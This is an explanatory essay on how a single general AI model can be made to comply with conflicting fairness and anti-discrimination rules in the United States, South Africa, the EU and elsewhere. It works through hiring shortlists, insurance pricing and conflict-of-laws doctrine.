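# How a single general AI model should handle conflicting fairness rules across jurisdictions

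## What fairness rules require and where an AI system can apply them

A general AI model is a system that a company trains once and that people in many countries then use for many tasks, such as drafting letters, answering legal questions and sorting job applicants. Some of those countries' laws forbid giving weight to a person's race or sex, others require large employers to consider both, and the lists of protected traits differ. Whoever supplies or builds on such a model has to decide how it behaves when these rules conflict.

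Suppose a company has several hundred employees in Chicago and several hundred in Johannesburg, with few black managers in either city. It asks the model to rank forty applicants for a management post, and the request could be worded identically in both cities. Under South Africa's *Employment Equity Act, 1998*, an employer with 50 or more employees must implement affirmative action measures for black people, women and people with disabilities, including preferential treatment of suitably qualified candidates. A Johannesburg ranking that gives some weight to group membership can therefore be lawful, and the employer's plan may call for it. In Chicago the same ranking exposes the employer to a lawsuit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, objects to any employment decision that race or sex motivates "in whole or in part",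 as the National Law Review summarised its guidance of March 2025. The EEOC's *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025) adds that this applies whichever group loses out.

### Discrimination and positive action

A fairness rule is a legally binding requirement about how to treat people or groups. "Fairness norm" is a wider term that also covers customs and moral convictions about fairness, which are not legally binding. Most fairness rules in employment rely on a list of protected characteristics, which are traits such as sex, race or religion that a law forbids using as grounds to disadvantage someone.

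Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes the EEOC's allegation that hiring software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup automatically rejected older applicants.

Indirect discrimination (disparate impact in the United States) occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Software can do this without referring to a protected characteristic. *Designing for Ethical AI* gives the example of a case in the Bologna labour court about an algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to score its riders. Nothing in the code referred to disability, but the algorithm ignored why a rider cancelled or missed a shift, so someone who stayed away because of a disability would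 lose standing just as someone who overslept would.

American employers whose selection procedure produces unequal results have to show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures explain how to do this, and are also the source of the four-fifths rule for comparing selection rates. That guidance is now in doubt. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins found a rescission of its interpretive parts on the EEOC's agenda for November 2026, and the Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines on disparate-impact liability are unconstitutional. DLA Piper's *US federal* advises employers to keep monitoring for unequal results anyway, which seems prudent because neither step amends the statute.

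Positive action, or affirmative action, takes group membership into account to reduce a group's disadvantage. South Africa's Act requires larger employers to take such action, and provides that measures consistent with the Act's purpose are not unfair discrimination. But the Act excludes quotas and does not require employers to bar people outside the designated groups.

A recent Labour Court case, summarised in Bowmans' *South Africa* (2026), shows how much judgement is still needed to apply these rules. A selection panel had strongly recommended a Ms Benjamin for promotion in the prisons department. The department refused to promote her because "coloured" women (the official category for people of mixed ancestry) were over-represented at that level nationally. They were under-represented, however, against the regional targets in the department's own plan. The court found the refusal irrational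 and unfair and awarded her twelve months' compensation. A model that applied a fixed bonus or penalty by group would repeat the department's mistake. The Citizen's *Labour minister pushes ahead with EE targets after ConCourt ruling* (2026) reported that the sector-wide targets that now underlie such plans remain in force while a constitutional challenge is pending.

American law is not the exact opposite of this. On June 30, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the vote does not reverse the Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* and *Johnson*, which allowed some voluntary plans.

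The lists of protected characteristics differ too. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 names race, colour, sex, national origin and religion, and separate statutes cover age and disability. South Africa's Act names nineteen grounds, including HIV status, political opinion and language, and adds "any other arbitrary ground". The South African list also names sexual orientation, while US federal employment law protects it because the Supreme Court decided in 2020 that "sex" covers it. India's constitution names caste, but Title VII and the South African list do not, so a person who loses a job over caste in Chicago or Johannesburg has to argue from a related term such as national origin, social origin or birth.

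Nationality can decide who benefits from positive action. South Africa's designated groups include only citizens by birth or descent and people who naturalised before 27 April 1994, or later if apartheid policy had kept them from naturalising before then. A black applicant who moved from Zimbabwe and naturalised in 2010 would usually fall outside these groups, and an ordinary CV would not show this.

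An employer has to know who belongs to a group to give weight to membership in it, or to check that nobody did, and governments also disagree about recording this information. Larger US employers have had to report the demographic make-up of their workforce every year since 1966, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). In July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that collecting the data may encourage employers to discriminate. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination.

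### Deciding, stating the law, and judging what is fair

How much a conflict between such rules matters depends on what the model is doing at the time.

When an AI model ranks applicants, scores a borrower or picks interview questions, it makes or shapes a decision about a person, and fairness rules bear directly on the result. A shortlist cannot set out both sides, as an essay could. There is good reason to doubt that models reliably follow even one country's rules in these decisions. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had 18 language models choose interview questions from a bank of 200, some permitted by US law and some not. Over roughly 100,000 trials, the models generally avoided the unlawful questions when the context put little pressure on them, but violations rose sharply as the pressure increased. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés that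 were identical except for the candidate's name. It found racial bias, the direction of which reversed from one generation of models to another. Neither experiment involved a conflict between countries' rules, which can only make the task harder.

A user may instead ask what the law is, for example whether a company may prefer women when it fills engineering posts. A correct answer can include two contradictory rules if it says which country each applies to, so the conflict does little harm. But the model can answer for the wrong country or rely on outdated law. A model whose training data ended in May 2026 would describe the EEOC's 1979 guidelines as current. One whose training data included only the headlines about their rescission might wrongly state that *Weber* and *Johnson* were no longer good law either.

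Usually no statute dictates what is fair, and people disagree about it within countries as well as between them. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court system choosing software to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. One product is fairly accurate overall but overstates the risk more often for black and male defendants. A second makes slightly more errors but spreads them evenly. A third is as accurate as the first and as even-handed as the second, but collects more sensitive personal data. Government frameworks for AI endorse accuracy, freedom from bias and privacy, but mostly don't rank them.

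Where the law sets no priority, Bambauer and Zarsky would accept a system whose developers made the trade-off deliberately. Their advice is for people who build decision tools, who have to choose. A model that someone only asks for an opinion can instead describe the trade-off and leave the choice to the person asking.

Real requests are harder to classify. If a manager pastes in three CVs and asks, "Which of these three would be the fairest choice?", the reply is a hiring recommendation, even though the question sounds like one about ethics. Discrimination law applies to what the manager does with that recommendation.

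### Provider, deployer and user

Several parties stand between the trained model and the person it affects. The provider develops the model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer uses it for its own purposes, as the company in Chicago and Johannesburg does. The user, here perhaps a recruiter, types the request. The applicant may never use the system. Sometimes a software firm builds a recruitment product on another company's model and becomes the provider of that product.

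Legal systems differ on which of these parties must answer for a discriminatory result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that the United States and the European Union allocate liability differently, although both treat discrimination in recruitment as a harm to regulate. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. In the United States, the software company Workday faces a lawsuit for allegedly violating federal laws on age, disability and civil rights. Under South Africa's Act, when someone alleges discrimination on a listed ground, the employer must prove that it did not happen, or that it was rational and not unfair, or otherwise justifiable. An employer who cannot explain why a model placed one applicant above another would have difficulty proving this.

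These parties can set the model's behaviour in four places. Training fixes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. The provider can add instructions that accompany every request. The deployer can add its own instructions and context, such as the fact that the vacancy is in Johannesburg. A filter can check the output before anyone sees it.

The provider controls the model's weights but does not know where the job is. The deployer does, but for the most part it can only instruct the model, which may not comply. In the interview experiment of Nghiem and colleagues, explicitly telling the models to comply with the law could improve their compliance, but violations still occurred. A filter could easily catch an unlawful interview question, but an unlawful ranking would be harder to catch, since one can rarely tell from a single shortlist whether sex or race counted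 in it.

### Territorial law and shared weights

Companies that operate in several countries have always faced incompatible rules, but a personnel manager in Johannesburg could apply South African law without considering the law in Illinois. A shared model removes that separation, because law is mostly territorial and the same weights serve deployers everywhere.

If the provider trains its model until race and sex never affect a ranking, the Chicago office gets roughly what the EEOC asks for, but the Johannesburg office gets a tool that is harder to use for the preferential treatment South African law provides for. Training the model to give that treatment would create a conflict with the US rules in Chicago instead. An update could also unintentionally change which applicants lose out for every deployer that adopts it, in all countries at once, because *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that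 the direction of racial bias can flip between model generations.

A provider could restore the old separation by using a different model for each country. In *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law student Aryan Sharma describes companies already doing something similar with data, setting up isolated environments by region to avoid the legal risk of moving it across borders. Each environment then needs its own compliance work, which large firms can absorb but smaller ones often cannot. Separate models would presumably cost far more than separate data environments. It would also be unclear which model should handle an applicant who lives in one country and applies for a job in another.

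### Agreement on the word "fairness"

*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that countries share the same principle of fairness and differ only over details. It compares how courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia approach AI with how Chinese courts do. The official wording is similar on both sides. British and Australian guidance warns of biased AI output, and China's Supreme People's Court requires AI products to be "free from discrimination and prejudice".

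Common law courts treat bias as a wrong to an individual, who has a right to equal treatment. Lim and Akdemir argue that Chinese courts treat it mainly as a threat to social harmony, because unequal rulings may lead to complaints, unrest and a loss of faith in the state. Common law systems therefore rely heavily on the affected party to challenge a biased result, while Chinese courts rely on databases of approved past cases and on supervision of judges who depart from them.

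"Transparency" similarly means different things in different jurisdictions. When a Chinese judge drafts a damages award outside the range suggested by a national system called Faxin 2.0, the system raises an alert, logs it and queues the case for a superior to review. The parties see the final judgment and its ordinary reasons, but not the alert or the suggested range. The process is transparent to the judge's superior, whereas a common law court would want it to be transparent to the parties.

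The paper covers AI in courts and does not test general models. It describes Chinese systems largely by their design and official aims, and acknowledges that daily practice may differ from both. The two systems chosen for comparison were also likely to diverge. According to the paper, French or German courts would probably share much of the common law understanding, and both sides could agree that a model that makes systematically inaccurate predictions is defective. The paper therefore does not establish that agreement on fairness is empty everywhere.

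The problem seems to extend beyond the contrast with China. American and South African hiring statutes both let an individual complain of discrimination, but they differ on what the word covers. An American official may call a preference for a black candidate discrimination, while the South African Act provides that the same preference, as part of a proper plan, is not unfair discrimination. Managers in Chicago and Johannesburg could both sincerely approve an instruction that the model "must not discriminate unfairly" and expect different rankings from it.

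Lim and Akdemir propose that international agreements require "local meaning statements", in which each jurisdiction declares how it puts a shared term into practice. Being this specific would also help a provider writing instructions for a model. "Be fair" doesn't settle what jurisdictions disagree about, but an instruction that lists the protected characteristics, and states whether group membership may count in a ranking and for whose benefit, can at least be compared with a particular country's law.

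## Checking whether two fairness rules can both be obeyed

A provider with such specific instructions can compare them with two countries' laws at once. Often the same behaviour can satisfy both laws, even when they appear to conflict. It makes sense to look for such behaviour before building separate versions of a model or deciding which country's law should take priority.

### The permitted-outputs test

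For a single task, such as drawing up a shortlist, each country's law permits some of the model's possible outputs and forbids the rest. A is the set of outputs that one law permits, and B is the set that the other permits.

Sometimes one rule forbids everything the other does and more, so a model that follows the stricter rule obeys both. For example, if one country forbids interview questions about pregnancy and religion, and another forbids only questions about pregnancy, a model that avoids both subjects complies in both countries.

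A and B can also overlap without either containing the other. Suppose one law requires at least 40% women on every shortlist and another requires at least 30% men. Neither is stricter, but any shortlist with between 40% and 70% women satisfies both.

Two laws are in an impossibility conflict if no output satisfies both. This happens when one law requires extra points for applicants from a disadvantaged caste and another forbids any points for caste.

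A model can usually obey two prohibitions by declining the task, so two laws are impossible to obey together only if at least one of them requires someone to act. In employment, that duty normally falls on the employer. A provider can therefore avoid a conflict by having its model refuse, but this leaves the work to its customers. For example, a model that refuses to give weight to race breaks no South African law, but an employer in Johannesburg must still carry out its employment equity plan and now has to do the part that involves race by hand.

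Checking countries two at a time is not enough for a model that many countries share. If there are three possible hiring tests and each of three countries bans a different one, any two countries have one acceptable test in common, but no test is acceptable in all three.

Each "output" in A and B should be a whole procedure, including the criteria, the cut-offs and the reasons for choosing them, because discrimination law often depends on how someone reached a result. Two employers could produce identical shortlists, one by scoring everybody alike and the other by adding points for race, and in the United States only the second would have a legal problem.

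Finally, two incompatible laws can both be obeyed if each applies only within its own jurisdiction, as in Chicago and Johannesburg. The conflict is more serious when both laws apply to the same applicant.

### *Hartford Fire* and its critics

American courts have used much the same test in disputes about which country may regulate a business. In the leading case, *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen state attorneys general and some private plaintiffs accused insurers of agreeing to withdraw certain kinds of liability cover from the American market. Some of the defendants were London reinsurers (firms that insure other insurers) that had made their agreements in England. They accepted that the effects in the United States were substantial, but argued that they had complied with British regulation and that an American court should therefore decline to hear the claims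 against them.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument five to four. Justice David Souter found no "true conflict" between the two countries' laws because the reinsurers "can comply with the laws of both". British law allowed the agreements but did not require them, while American law prohibited them, so the set of actions permitted in the United States lay inside the set permitted in Britain.

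Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, called this proposition "breathtakingly broad" and predicted needless clashes with America's closest trading partners. The fullest criticism came from Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor who had helped write the Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, a reference work that both sides of the Court cited. Lowenfeld (1995), in *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe*, accused Souter of misquoting the Restatement and treating a limit on one stage of its analysis as a definition of conflict. The sentence about complying with both laws applied to a late stage, which courts reach only after finding that each country has a reasonable claim to regulate. The Restatement's example was a company that must keep its books on a cash basis for one country and on an accrual basis for another, which is inconvenient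 but possible.

For Lowenfeld, conflict is also about "interests, values and competing priorities". He imagined three arrangements. In the first, a British minister had to approve such agreements. In the second, they took effect unless the minister objected within thirty days. In the third, an industry committee approved them. None would compel a reinsurer to do anything, but each could express a policy that American law would override.

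Lowenfeld had worked for the London defendants, and other scholars disagreed with him. *The Supreme Court and International Law*, a comment in the same journal, argues that the Court "got the law right". Weighing each country's interests case by case has also lost support. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, by a lawyer who worked on the case as a Supreme Court clerk, says that the Court later called that approach "too complex to prove workable" and that the Restatement dropped it in 2018. The lawyer also reads *Hartford Fire* as supporting a defence for companies that foreign law forces to break American law. The company must show that it probably faced severe sanctions and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

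Souter's question is the right one to start with because a compliance team can answer it. But Lowenfeld's objection applies strongly to a shared model. If the provider always picks the stricter rule, the strictest country sets policy for all the others, including those whose legislatures deliberately left people free to choose.

### A shortlist under two laws

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a written test for a job, and 60 men and 30 women pass. The women's pass rate is 30% and the men's is 60%, a ratio of 0.5. Women make up 30 of the 90 people on the shortlist, or 33%.

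Suppose there are two laws. The ratio law applies the four-fifths rule and forbids separate cut-offs for men and women. The share law requires the shortlist to be at least 40% women. The written test violates both laws.

Under the real four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as adverse impact, which the employer then has to justify (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*). The imaginary ratio law is stricter because it treats any ratio below 0.8 as a violation.

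The employer can't obey both laws by lowering the pass mark for women only, because the ratio law forbids separate cut-offs whatever ratio they produce. Ten more women would bring the shortlist to 60 men and 40 women, which satisfies the share law but gives a ratio of only 0.67. Reaching 0.8 would take 18 more women instead of ten.

Suppose instead that the employer finds a work-sample test that predicts performance equally well, and that 50 men and 40 women pass it with the same cut-off. The ratio is 0.8 and women make up 44% of the shortlist, so the employer satisfies both laws and still has a shortlist of 90 people. The laws seemed to conflict only because the employer had considered just one test and one way of fixing it. The margin is thin, though, since the ratio would be 0.78 if one fewer woman passed.

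The result also depends on the proportion of women among applicants. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and the women's pass rate is *r* times the men's, women make up *r*/(1 + *r*) of the shortlist. At the four-fifths rule's minimum ratio of 0.8, their share is 44%, so any test that meets that rule also meets the 40% requirement.

If *M* men and *W* women apply, and women pass at *r* times the men's rate, women's share of those who pass is *rW*/(*rW* + *M*). This reaches 40% only if *r* is at least two-thirds of *M*/*W*. With 150 men and 50 women, women have to pass at twice the men's rate. But the four-fifths rule also protects men, so *r* cannot exceed 1.25, and no test can satisfy both laws. The laws conflict in this way whenever women make up less than about 35% of applicants, so an employer might remove the conflict by persuading more women to apply.

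Sharma and Molamohammadi also point out that the regulations leave unclear whether the rule applies at screening, at interview or at the final hire. If a model's shortlist has a ratio of 0.8 and the interviews that follow also have a ratio of 0.8, the overall ratio is 0.64, so the process as a whole fails even though each stage passes. The calculation also requires the employer to know each applicant's sex, but some countries restrict the collection of sensitive data.

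### What *Ricci* lets an employer change

The employer in this example prefers the work-sample test partly because more women pass it, and American law limits how far an employer may act on that reason. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned promotion exams in the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The black and Hispanic pass rates were far below the four-fifths threshold. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were white.

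Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city threw the results out, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters with good scores sued.

They won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had acted because of race, and that an employer may do this to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides a large gap in pass rates, the employer needs strong evidence that the test was not related to the job, or that the employer was refusing an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. New Haven had neither kind of evidence. Its consultants had interviewed officers and ridden along with them to learn what the jobs involved, and had written the questions from sources the fire chief approved.

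The Supreme Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. But once candidates have studied for the test and taken it, they can expect the results to count. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer cannot lower the pass mark for women.

The employer in the example should therefore compare the two tests before anyone takes either. If it gives the written test, sees 60 men and 30 women pass, and then switches, it is in much the same position as New Haven, though its defence would be somewhat better because it could point to an equally valid alternative.

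It is harder to say when an AI model has "given" a test. A developer who tries several sets of criteria on old applications before a vacancy opens is presumably still designing the test. A recruiter who sees too few women in a ranking, rewrites the prompt and runs it again on the same applicants is closer to discarding a result. Rerunning a prompt takes seconds, so a recruiter could easily do this without noticing that it raises a legal question. Setting the criteria before the first run would avoid most of the problem.

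The Justice Department now takes a narrower view of what employers may do. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, set out its position in a formal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion treats even race-neutral action as intentional discrimination when the purpose is to alter racial balance, and cites an appeals court decision that extended the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex. On this view, choosing the work-sample test because more women pass it could be unlawful even at the design stage.

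Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a published reply by former agency leaders. They object that the *Ricci* majority already reconciled the two prohibitions, and that the Department relies instead on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Their reading seems better, given what the majority wrote about test design. But the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is likely to guide the agencies that bring enforcement cases, so an employer would be wise to record job-related reasons for the test it chooses.

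### South African targets and Title VII

South Africa requires larger employers to adopt measures that include preferences by race and sex, which Title VII generally forbids in the US. It is close to impossible for an employer's whole plan to satisfy both rules.

Both rules are easier to obey in a single ranking. Since the South African Act excludes quotas, an employer may be able to rank candidates for one vacancy without regard to race and pursue its targets through recruitment, training and other appointments. That ranking would be lawful in both countries. The employer cannot obey both rules if it can meet its plan only by giving preference in that appointment.

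As of 2026, the law is unsettled in both countries. The constitutional challenge to South Africa's sector targets is still pending. In the United States, the Office of Legal Counsel has raised, but not adopted, the argument that later decisions have fatally undercut *Weber* and *Johnson*, which allow some voluntary plans. It claims more firmly that employers may use race only to remedy specific instances of past discrimination. That limit would leave almost no overlap with a South African plan based on the make-up of the workforce.

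Both laws can apply to the same person. Transnational Litigation Blog explains that Congress extended Title VII to US citizens who work abroad for American companies or for foreign companies that Americans control, with an exception for discrimination required by the law of the country where they work. Suppose an American citizen applies for a post in the Johannesburg office of the Chicago company and loses to a black South African whom the employer's plan favours. If South African law required that preference, the exception applies and there is no conflict. If South African law only allowed it, Title VII still applies and the employer should not have used the preference. The South African Act requires measures but leaves employers some choice among them, so a court could plausibly decide either way.

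### Sex-based insurance prices

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let member states make exceptions where actuarial data supported the difference. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception from 21 December 2012, and insurers covered by the directive have since had to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits on new contracts. Most US states still allow life insurers to price by sex, although California ended this for car insurance in 2019.

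These American laws allow different prices but don't require them, so charging equal prices, as the EU rule requires, satisfies both.

An insurer can still lose money if it charges men and women the same price and its competitors don't. Suppose claims cost 900 dollars a year for a typical young man and 500 for a typical young woman, and an insurer with equal numbers of each charges everyone 700. A competitor that prices by sex can offer the women close to 500, and many of them will leave. The first insurer keeps the men, who pay 700 and cost 900. This doesn't happen in the EU, because competitors must follow the same rule. A provider that built equal pricing into a model worldwide would break no law, but American insurers would have good reason not to use the model.

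Removing sex from the data also doesn't ensure compliance. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, insurers may use factors that correlate with sex if they affect risk in their own right, such as a car's engine size. A model that inferred an applicant's sex from a first name and priced accordingly would violate the ruling.

### Disparate impact in the United States and the EU

Under EU law, an employer can justify indirect discrimination only by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies in Executive Order 14281 to move away from disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed that liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

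The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, arguing that disparate impact should serve only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The office did not address age discrimination.

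The agencies are revising their guidance to match. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective July 31, 2026. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects little practical impact on private employers. The EEOC's planned rescission would take effect in January 2027 and would not bind other agencies, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Private applicants can still sue under the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991.

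An employer can follow most of the American rules without breaking EU law. Suppose a company requires a university degree for warehouse work, and the requirement excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group. In the EU, the company would have to show that the degree is necessary. American enforcers may now presume that the requirement is job-related, but no American rule obliges the company to keep it. Dropping the requirement because warehouse staff don't need a degree satisfies both legal systems.

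Under the Office of Legal Counsel's argument, dropping the requirement could still be intentional discrimination if the company's records show that it did so only to change the ethnic mix. EU law requires a justification for the practice, not an intent to change the mix, and a company can check whether the practice is justified without aiming for any particular mix.

### Same-sex relationships

More than sixty countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts, while others, including South Africa and the EU's member states, prohibit workplace discrimination based on sexual orientation. The two kinds of law often concern different acts, even though they appear to conflict sharply. A criminal law about sexual conduct does not set rules for how an employer ranks applicants. A model that ignores sexual orientation, and does not try to infer it from voluntary work listed on a CV, would usually comply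 with both.

Rules about speech and services are more difficult. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes knowingly publishing or distributing material that promotes homosexuality with up to twenty years in prison. Uganda's Constitutional Court upheld most of the Act in 2024. South Africa's equality legislation, by contrast, forbids businesses from discriminating unfairly on the basis of sexual orientation when they provide services.

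Suppose a travel company uses a model to plan honeymoons. In Johannesburg, the company would be discriminating unlawfully if the model helped a man and a woman but refused two men. In Kampala, the company could be prosecuted if the model helped the two men and a court read "promotes" broadly. The model could comply with both laws by refusing to plan honeymoons for anyone, but that would deny the service to every couple in order to avoid serving some of them.

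Even declining a task would not satisfy a law that required companies to report people. The Ugandan Act originally imposed a duty to report suspected offences, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in the same 2024 ruling. Handing over a customer's name because he is gay would clearly be discrimination under South African law.

| Pair of rules | Type | What satisfies both | Where the common ground ends |
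|---|---|---|---|
| South African employment equity targets and Title VII | Overlap for some single rankings; close to impossibility for a whole plan | A ranking that ignores group membership, combined with wider recruitment and training | An appointment in which the employer can meet its plan only by giving preference |
| EU ban on sex-based insurance prices and US state laws that allow them | One rule inside the other | The same price for men and women | A law that required different prices |
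| EU indirect discrimination law and US federal policy since April 2025 | One rule inside the other, with a dispute over motive | A job-related test or requirement, chosen in advance for job-related reasons | A change made only to alter the mix of groups, if courts accept the Office of Legal Counsel's view |
| Protection of same-sex relationships and laws that criminalise them | Overlap in most hiring; close to impossibility for some services | Ignoring sexual orientation when ranking applicants | A service that one law requires on equal terms and another makes a crime, or a duty to report |

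## Deciding which country's rules govern a given use

When no single behaviour satisfies two countries' fairness rules, someone has to decide which rule governs. The decision also matters when a compromise exists, since an employer has little reason to follow the rule of a country with no connection to the job. Courts face this problem whenever a dispute has links to more than one country, and the rules for solving it are called conflict of laws, or private international law. Under these rules, a judge in Berlin sometimes decides a case under Colorado law.

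### Which court and which law

A court with a cross-border case has to decide whether it has jurisdiction, meaning the authority to hear the case, and which country's law applies. Judges traditionally settle jurisdiction first, as Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*. The separation between the two questions is especially strict in the EU, where a court that has jurisdiction generally cannot decline a case on the grounds that a foreign court would be more suitable.

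A German court can hear a claim against a company and still decide it under another country's law. The choice of court matters, though, because each court follows its own country's rules for choosing which law applies. Almost all EU countries now share these rules, so the same national law should apply wherever in the EU someone sues. The EU and the United States have no such common rules, so the same claim could succeed in Berlin under one country's law and fail in Denver under another's.

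### The steps a court follows

Suppose a Dutch company employs a Spanish woman in its Lyon office, and she sues it in a Dutch court for unpaid holiday pay. Once the court has accepted the case, it works through roughly these steps:

1. Classify the issue. The court decides what kind of legal question it faces, such as a contract, an injury outside any contract, or a point of procedure. Holiday pay is a question about an employment contract.
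2. Find the connecting factor, which is the fact that ties this kind of issue to one country's law. For employment contracts in the EU, it is normally the place where the employee habitually works, here Lyon.
3. Apply the law of that place. The Dutch court uses the French rules on holiday pay.
4. Check for overriding mandatory rules, which a state applies to a case whatever law would otherwise govern it. The court asks whether any Dutch rule of this kind covers the claim.
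5. Check the public policy exception. The court may refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result would be plainly incompatible with the basic values of its own legal system. French holiday pay would not come close.

The American Law Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022), part of a planned new Restatement of conflict of laws, would have courts decide first which laws cover the facts, and only then which of those laws has priority. In one of its examples, a state requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week, and its courts read the statute as covering only work done inside the state. A company headquartered there has employees who work entirely in a neighbouring state. Those employees cannot use the overtime statute, wherever they sue. Even if the two states' laws differ, they don't conflict, because only one of them covers the work.

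The American Law Institute advises against saying that a law "applies" unless the meaning is clear, because the word can refer to the law's scope or to its priority over other laws. Anyone compiling a list of fairness rules for a model should record scope and priority separately. A statute about "work performed in this state" sets its own scope, and courts everywhere should respect that limit. A statute providing that a state's law "shall govern" certain cases gives that law priority, but only the state's own courts have to follow it.

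### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, generally lets the parties to a contract choose which country's law governs it. Article 8 limits this choice for employees. An employer can write into the contract that Texas law governs, but the employee keeps any protections that cannot be waived under the law that would otherwise apply. If the parties have not chosen a law, the contract is governed by the law of the country where the employee habitually works or, failing that, the country from which they habitually work. A temporary posting abroad does not change this. If there is no habitual place of work, the court applies the law of the country where the place of business that hired the employee is located. In either case, the court can apply another country's law if the contract is more closely connected with that country.

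Article 9 defines overriding mandatory rules narrowly, as rules that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests. Many employment rules do not meet that definition, even though the parties cannot contract out of them. A minimum notice period, for example, may protect every employee in a country without being crucial to its political, social or economic organisation. A court may always apply its own country's overriding rules. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties have to perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful. Under Article 21, a court may refuse to apply a foreign provision only if applying it would be "manifestly incompatible" with the public policy of the court's own country.

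The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), or Rome II, covers obligations that don't come from a contract, such as compensation for an injury. Article 4 normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the act that caused it took place elsewhere. If the person responsible and the person harmed both live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can depart from both rules when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. Article 16 preserves the overriding mandatory rules of the court's own country, and Article 26 repeats the public policy exception.

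Both regulations can require a court to apply the law of a country outside the EU. If parts of a country have their own legal rules, the regulations treat each part as a separate country, so a German court could apply the law of Colorado as distinct from that of Texas.

### The *Nikiforidis* case

In a dispute about a teacher's pay, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how far a court may go in applying another country's overriding rules. Grigorios Nikiforidis, a Greek national, worked for the Greek state at the Greek primary school in Nuremberg. In 2010 Greece passed two laws to reduce its public deficit, and his gross pay fell. German law governed his contract, and he argued that he did not have to accept the cut.

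The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that a court may apply overriding mandatory rules as law only if they belong to its own country or to the country where the contract is performed. Germany was both, so the German court could not apply the Greek laws, directly or indirectly. The EU states' duty to cooperate sincerely with each other did not change this. However, the German court could take the Greek laws into account as facts if a rule of German law made them relevant.

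*Pay Day* (von Hein, 2017) reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court in the end found no such rule, because under German law an employee does not have to accept a permanent pay cut merely because the employer is short of money. The teacher kept his pay, and the reference to the Court of Justice turned out to be partly hypothetical. The title of another commentary, *Reinforcing the Public Law Taboo*, refers to courts' long-standing reluctance to enforce a foreign state's public law.

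Treating a foreign law as a fact can change the result of a case. Suppose an employer's home country threatens to fine it for recording its employees' religion, and a German court is deciding whether the employer should have kept such records. The court would not be enforcing the foreign ban, but if German law required only reasonable efforts, the threat of a fine could help show what was reasonable.

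### American approaches and "true conflicts"

American courts once relied mostly on fixed territorial rules, which were predictable but often seemed to produce arbitrary results. The law professor Brainerd Currie proposed interest analysis instead, in which the court asks what policy each state's law serves and whether applying the law to the case would further that policy. If it would, the state is "interested". When only one state is interested, its law governs. When two are interested and their laws differ, there is a true conflict.

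A true conflict in this sense can exist even when a company can obey both laws, unlike an impossibility conflict. Suppose State A forbids employers to ask applicants about their previous salary, in order to protect people who work there, while State B deliberately leaves its employers free to ask. If a company from State B is hiring for a job in State A, the conflict is true because both states have an interest, but the company can obey both laws by not asking.

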